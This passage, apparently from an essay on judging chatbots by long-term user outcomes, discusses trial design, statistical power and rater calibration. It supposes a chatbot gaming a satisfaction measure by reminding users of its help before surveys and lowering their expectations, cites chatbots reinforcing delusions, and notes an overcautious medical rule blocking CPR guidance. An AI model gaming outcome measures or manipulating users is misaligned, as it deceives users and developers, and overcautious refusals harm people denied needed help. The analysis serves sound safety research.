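A chosen outcome can also be gamed. One participant in the platform workshop described a company that finds a link between engagement after seven days and engagement after sixty. If the company then sends users a notification every seven days, seven-day engagement rises but no longer predicts sixty-day engagement. A chatbot trained on satisfaction after six months might learn to remind users, shortly before the survey, how much it has helped them. It might also encourage them to expect less of themselves, so that they feel more satisfied with the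 same life.

Distorted beliefs are even harder to catch because the people who hold them are often satisfied, as Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggested. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of people who spent days or weeks in conversations that reinforced a delusion. In these cases, relatives were often the ones who noticed the deterioration and called for help. Someone convinced that they have made a great discovery might still report a strong sense of purpose six months later.

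A developer can reduce this problem with measures that don't depend on the user's opinion. It could ask users to write a difficult message without help, or ask a friend the user has nominated how the user seems to be doing. These measures are more expensive and more intrusive, so they are realistic for a trial of a few hundred people but not for routine training on millions of conversations.

### Rules that results can overturn

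Since observing long-term effects is slow and rules are untested, a developer could start with a rule and revise it if measured effects contradict it. For example, the rule might be that a chatbot asks users what they want to say before drafting anything, and the developer would revise it if a six-month trial found that it left people worse off. The developer would need to write down beforehand what result would justify changing the rule, and give someone the authority to change it even if users like the current version.

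A developer may keep a harmful rule because the trial was too small to detect the harm. A trial just large enough to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations reliably would detect an effect of 0.05 only about 11% of the time. If the developer treats "no significant difference" as a reason to keep the rule, the rule could do mild harm for years. Testing many rules creates the opposite problem. If none of 20 rules had any effect, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one appeared significantly harmful. The developer would have to repeat a surprising trial before acting on it, and may have a new model by then.

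The developer could write an exception for people the rule fails, such as those who write in a second language, but would have to plan for that group in advance and recruit enough of its members.

### Using outcomes to train raters

A developer could keep its raters and use observed outcomes to find out which of them forecast well. It couldn't tell from a single case whether a rater was right, because nobody can see how that user would have fared with a different response. The developer would instead have to ask raters to predict the results of randomised comparisons between two chatbots.

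A developer would need about 190 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rater who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. No developer is likely to run that many year-long trials. A developer could use results after a few weeks instead, but it would then select raters who are good at predicting early effects, which may be a different skill from predicting long-term ones.

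A handful of trials would be enough to correct an error that most raters share, but the correction might not apply to other kinds of conversation. Workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate index performs well only among experiments of the same kind, and that using one built from notification experiments to evaluate the ranking of posts could be very misleading. Similarly, raters who have learned from message-writing trials may be no better at judging how to comfort someone after a death.

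### Dividing the work by type of harm

Some harms are too serious to wait for evidence that they have happened. If none of 3,000 people in a trial comes to severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A larger trial would rule out lower rates, but it would expose more people to the danger. A common-sense ban on chatbots urging isolated users to cut off their friends is better than an experiment. Observation is more useful for small, common effects, such as any benefit of coaching over ghostwriting. Nobody knows the answer for certain in these cases, and a mistake does limited damage to each person before the developer corrects it.

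To divide the work this way, a developer has to know beforehand how common and how severe each harm is. Dependence is hard to classify in advance because the same nightly help may do most users little harm and a few users serious harm, and only after months. The developer could forbid the clearest warning signs and study the rest, but a severe case might begin with the ordinary requests it had chosen only to study.

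Rules for rare harms also go largely untested, because a trial large enough to check them would rarely be practical. An overcautious rule could therefore cause harm without anyone noticing. For example, a rule against detailed medical advice might stop a chatbot from explaining CPR to someone who needs to perform it. Complaints could reveal some of these cases. Li, Jiang and Liu propose letting users report a harmful pattern without having to identify a specific offending sentence. Such reports can't establish how common a harm is or whether the chatbot caused it, but they can alert a developer to a harm that its rules don't cover.
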